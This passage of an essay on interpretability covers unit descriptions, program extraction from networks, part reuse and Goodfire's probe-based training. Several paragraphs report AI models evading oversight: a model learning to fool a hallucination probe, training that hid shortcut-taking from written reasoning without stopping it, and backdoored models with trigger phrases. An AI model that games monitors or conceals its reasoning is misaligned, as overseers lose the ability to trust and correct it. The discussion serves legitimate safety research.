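Another objection concerns the choice of texts. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that an explanation is useful when it predicts behaviour in new situations, and proposes testing whether it tells people more than they would learn from reading the prompt. The post suggests trying gibberish, prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, and invented patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. These are fair demands, because people worried about safety mostly want to know what a model will do on unusual inputs.

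### Three readable units and an unknown sum

Even a complete list of correct descriptions of a network's units leaves out how the units work together. For example, suppose a small network adds binary numbers one column at a time. In each column, it receives a digit from each number and the carry from the column before. It has three units. The first switches on when at least one of these inputs is 1, the second when at least two are, and the third when all three are.

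| Inputs equal to 1 | At least one | At least two | All three | Digit to write | New carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Anyone could name these units, and each has exactly one job. The addition happens in the outgoing weights:

digit = (at least one) − (at least two) + (all three)

carry = (at least two)

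With other outgoing weights, the same three units could take a majority vote or check whether any input is 1. Someone who knew only the units' names couldn't tell which of these the network computes.

In a large model, the connections may be the harder part. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects a typical well-trained transformer to pack overlapping features into the residual stream but not into the units of its feed-forward layers, partly because overlap everywhere would create too much noise. The numbers make this plausible. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 14,336 units, or 458,752 units in all, and they write into a residual stream of only 4,096 numbers. Two random directions in a space that large overlap by about 1/√4,096, or 1/64. If 1,000 units with random directions were active at similar strength, their stray signals would typically add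 up to

√1,000 ÷ 64 ≈ 0.5

or half of what one unit contributes along its own direction. Training can arrange the directions better than chance, but there isn't room to keep them all apart. A reader who has named both the sending and the receiving unit still has to work out which of many faint signals between them matter.

Researchers have already found some such routes, in which a small set of ordinary units represents an intermediate step. For example, when a question asks for the capital of the state a city is in, the units represent the state. Researchers have changed the answer by changing those units.

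If ordinary units are as readable as these studies suggest, one argument for special designs is weaker. Networks have always computed their output through ordinary units, and the objection was that people couldn't read them. Designers who change a network to make its units readable now have to show that it improves on an unmodified network examined with current tools.

Describing the units of an ordinary network doesn't give them fewer connections, so it doesn't much weaken the argument for building in sparse connections. OpenAI's weight-sparse models take a lot of compute, but their units have only a few dozen connections each. Descriptions are a more direct alternative to building in named concepts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap picked units by their descriptions and used the units' output vectors to steer open models, without any further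 training. This worked about as well as steering methods that need training. When used to detect harmful text, the units usually beat keyword searches but did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Turning a network into a program

A developer who wants to reuse a part needs more than a description of it, ideally a program that does the same job and that people can read, test and change.

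Suppose a recurrent network has learned binary addition from examples. Its internal state after each column might be a pair of numbers such as (0.91, −0.33), which means nothing to a reader. But only one fact about earlier columns affects the rest of the sum, namely whether there is a carry, so the states are likely to fall into two clusters. Software can call one cluster 0 and the other 1, then record what the network does with each combination of state and digits. With two states and four possible pairs of digits, the table has eight rows. A search for short formulas that fit all eight can then find

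total = a + b + carry

where the digit to write is the remainder when the total is divided by 2, and the new carry is 1 if the total is at least 2.

*Opening the AI Black Box* (Michaud et al., 2024) introduced MIPS, which automates this kind of extraction. MIPS converts a trained recurrent network's states into integers, treats the result as a finite state machine, searches for formulas, and writes the algorithm in Python. It solved 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 failed to solve by writing programs directly. GPT-4 solved 30 in total.

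These were small networks for tasks with exact answers. A state of 30 independent yes-or-no facts has more than a billion possible values, and a table with a row for each is useless to a reader. The approach works only if the network keeps very little information about its earlier inputs, which is true of an adder but not of a language model.

AI systems can also write the readable model directly, without first fitting a network to the data. In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (2025), Castro and colleagues had a language model write short programs to predict the choices of people and animals in a task with rewards. Software scored the programs, and the language model then modified the best ones. For all three species they studied, the programs predicted behaviour better than the best models scientists had written by hand.

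A program found this way may reach the same answers as the network by different steps, as can happen with decision trees fitted to networks. It would then not explain how the network works. This matters less for Shah's plan, because developers who put a part into a new system need it to work and be understandable, whether or not the old network did it the same way.

For large language models, the closest thing to extraction is the test by Tigges and colleagues, which replaced a unit's activations with predictions from its description. The predictions recovered 73% of the repairable damage, which is impressive for a description of a few English words. But the description can't serve as a component, because it takes a whole language model to interpret it and predict the activations of one unit. Small errors are also likely to add up when many units are replaced together, as they did when Yan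 and colleagues rewrote every weight matrix in GPT-2 Small.

Turning a program back into part of a network has become easier. In Lehmann's experiments, language models turned the rules of games into working weights. This suggests that people can have a part converted once they have it as a program, so the bottleneck is getting the program.

### Building the next system

A developer who has an adder can copy it into a larger network, freeze its weights, and train the rest of the network to use it when needed. It isn't clear how far this approach extends to whole models. If the next network has ten times as many parameters, parts copied from the old one make up at most a tenth of it. People would know least about the other nine tenths, which presumably make the new network more capable.

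The old parts may also be too coarse. Cammarata found that a single car unit in a small image network corresponds to several narrower units in a larger network. Developers who froze the general car unit would keep a part they understood, but the new network would have to learn the finer distinctions elsewhere or would lack them.

A commenter on Wentworth's dialogue proposed reusing the categories instead of the weights. Software would learn a set of topics from the questions people ask a leading model and tag the training data with them. Each example would then train only a shared base and the components for its tags. A request for Python code would take less compute to answer because it wouldn't need the components that store facts about a small town in New Jersey. This resembles GRAM, except that the topics are learned from data. The commenter reported no experiment, and the units for a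 topic are often spread across several experts in a mixture-of-experts model, so it is uncertain whether topics from users' questions would be a good way to divide a network.

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* describes a more flexible form of reuse, in which developers keep training the same network and use what they have learned about its parts to choose what it learns next. In ordinary training, a model learns from every aspect of an example. For instance, a model trained on sums worked out in the voice of a pirate gets better at arithmetic but also learns to talk like a pirate.

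To see this coming, the company uses the features of a sparse autoencoder, each of which has a label and a direction in the residual stream. The gradient gives the direction in which training would push the activations. For each token, software computes

effect = feature's activation × (feature's direction · gradient)

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. It then averages over the text. In the pirate example, this brings up features for pirate speech, encouraging language and sentences that begin with "So", alongside the useful ones. A developer could say "stop talking like a pirate", and software could match that request to the labels. Goodfire also imagines a language model with a written set of principles making such choices for every example.

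The obvious next step is to subtract the part of the gradient that points along the pirate direction. Goodfire warns that this fails, because the data still reward pirate speech and training finds another way to express it. Suppose the tendency to talk like a pirate is

0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂

and the label "pirate speech" covers only h₁. Training pushes the activations in the direction (0.6, 0.8), and a step of that size raises the tendency by 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. With the labelled part removed, the step is (0, 0.8) and raises it by 0.64. The model needs 56% more steps to learn the same habit, and the habit now sits where the label doesn't point. A complete label would help with the directions that already exist, but further training can create new ones.

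### Rewards from a frozen copy

Goodfire says there are ways around this, and groups them under the principle of not fighting gradient descent. In its main example, Goodfire trained a probe (a small classifier that reads a network's activations) to detect hallucinations, which are false statements that a model makes up. It then used the probe's output as a reward in further training.

Many researchers expect such training to teach a model to fool the probe. If the probe reads the network in training, the network can keep making things up and change only the activations the probe reads. In this method, the probe instead reads a frozen copy of the original model, whose activations depend only on the text it receives. The network in training can therefore earn more reward only by writing different text. It could still learn a style of writing that makes the probe score false statements as true.

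According to Goodfire, the method removed hallucinations effectively and held up over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning. More surprisingly, the probe still detected hallucinations in the newly trained network. These are the company's claims about its own product, but the design does block the easiest way to cheat.

Critics worry more broadly that if developers use interpretability tools in training, those tools may no longer work as an independent check on the result. In an example from Google's 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, training pressure on a model's written reasoning reduced open talk of shortcuts but not their use. Goodfire acknowledges the tension and suggests using one set of tools for training and another for testing. That would help only if the two sets have different blind spots. Two methods that both assume each concept is a single direction would probably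 miss the same things.

The company says it does not want to write networks by hand. It says it agrees with Sutton, because its methods use additional computation for gradient descent, which is a general procedure. It wants a degree of control between accepting any algorithm that gives the right outputs and writing the program itself. So far, its techniques handle relatively simple behaviours, mostly learning or unlearning selected things and rewiring small circuits.

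### Keeping the meaning

If developers freeze the adder's weights inside a larger network, training the other layers can still stop it from adding correctly. The "at least two" unit sums its inputs and switches on above 1.5. If the earlier layers come to represent a 1 as 0.7, two 1s sum to only 1.4, so the unit stays off and the adder fails to carry. Later layers can also start using the adder's output for something else. To preserve a part's meaning, developers have to control its inputs and how later layers use its output, or keep checking both.

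Parts that continue to train can drift on their own. The unit that went from "iy" to "do it yourself" would have outgrown an early label, though someone following it through training could have updated the label. Goodfire lists this drift and the way different parts adapt to each other among the hardest open problems for its approach, because tools built for an early version of a network may not fit a later one.

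Short periods of further training seem to do less damage. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap compared each unit in a fine-tuned model with the same unit before fine-tuning. They examined models that researchers had given hidden behaviours, such as one that appears only after a trigger phrase, and concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions the units acquired earlier. Their descriptions helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. These results are encouraging for carrying labels from a base model to its fine-tuned versions, but training a much more capable system would change the network much more.

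Developers sometimes train a model to lose hazardous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap also tested methods for doing this with knowledge about cyberattacks, and most of them appear to hide the knowledge without removing it. A developer who reuses a part after training away its unwanted abilities may therefore carry those abilities into the next system.

### What would one fully understood model be worth?

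Nobody has yet understood a language model well enough to carry out the whole plan, and two of the groups best placed to try have changed their priorities. Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress directly. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team long aimed to understand the mechanisms of networks fully but now favours work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so developers now need ways to monitor that reasoning inside the model.

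The argument over what complete understanding would bring is therefore still hypothetical. In the November 2025 discussion of Wentworth's dialogue, the commenter hoped that people could learn from a readable GPT-3 or GPT-4 how to hand-code much of a better model, perhaps with a slot for whatever goal developers chose. The OpenAI researcher thought a readable model would be extremely valuable even if aliens handed it over without instructions for building another, but doubted that understanding it would make training much cheaper.

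The amount of computation that hand-written parts could save depends on how much of the training goes into things people can write down. If they replaced 30% of the training computation, the same budget would train a model that would otherwise need 1/0.7, or about 1.4, times as much. If they replaced 90%, the factor would be 10. Binary addition is short enough to write by hand, but much of what a language model learns is more like the names of password-cracking tools and small towns, which nobody would want to enter by hand. The saving is therefore probably closer to 30% than to 90%, which supports the OpenAI researcher's view.

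InceptionV1 also fits that view. Engineers improved the architecture through ordinary research on performance, without first having to understand the old network, and readability came as a side effect. But the commenter hopes for a goal slot more for control than to save computation, so a short piece of structure could be valuable even if it saved none.

Shah's plan would only require parts from an older model to remain readable inside the next one without limiting its performance. The commenter hoped these parts would make the next model cheaper to train, but the plan doesn't depend on that.
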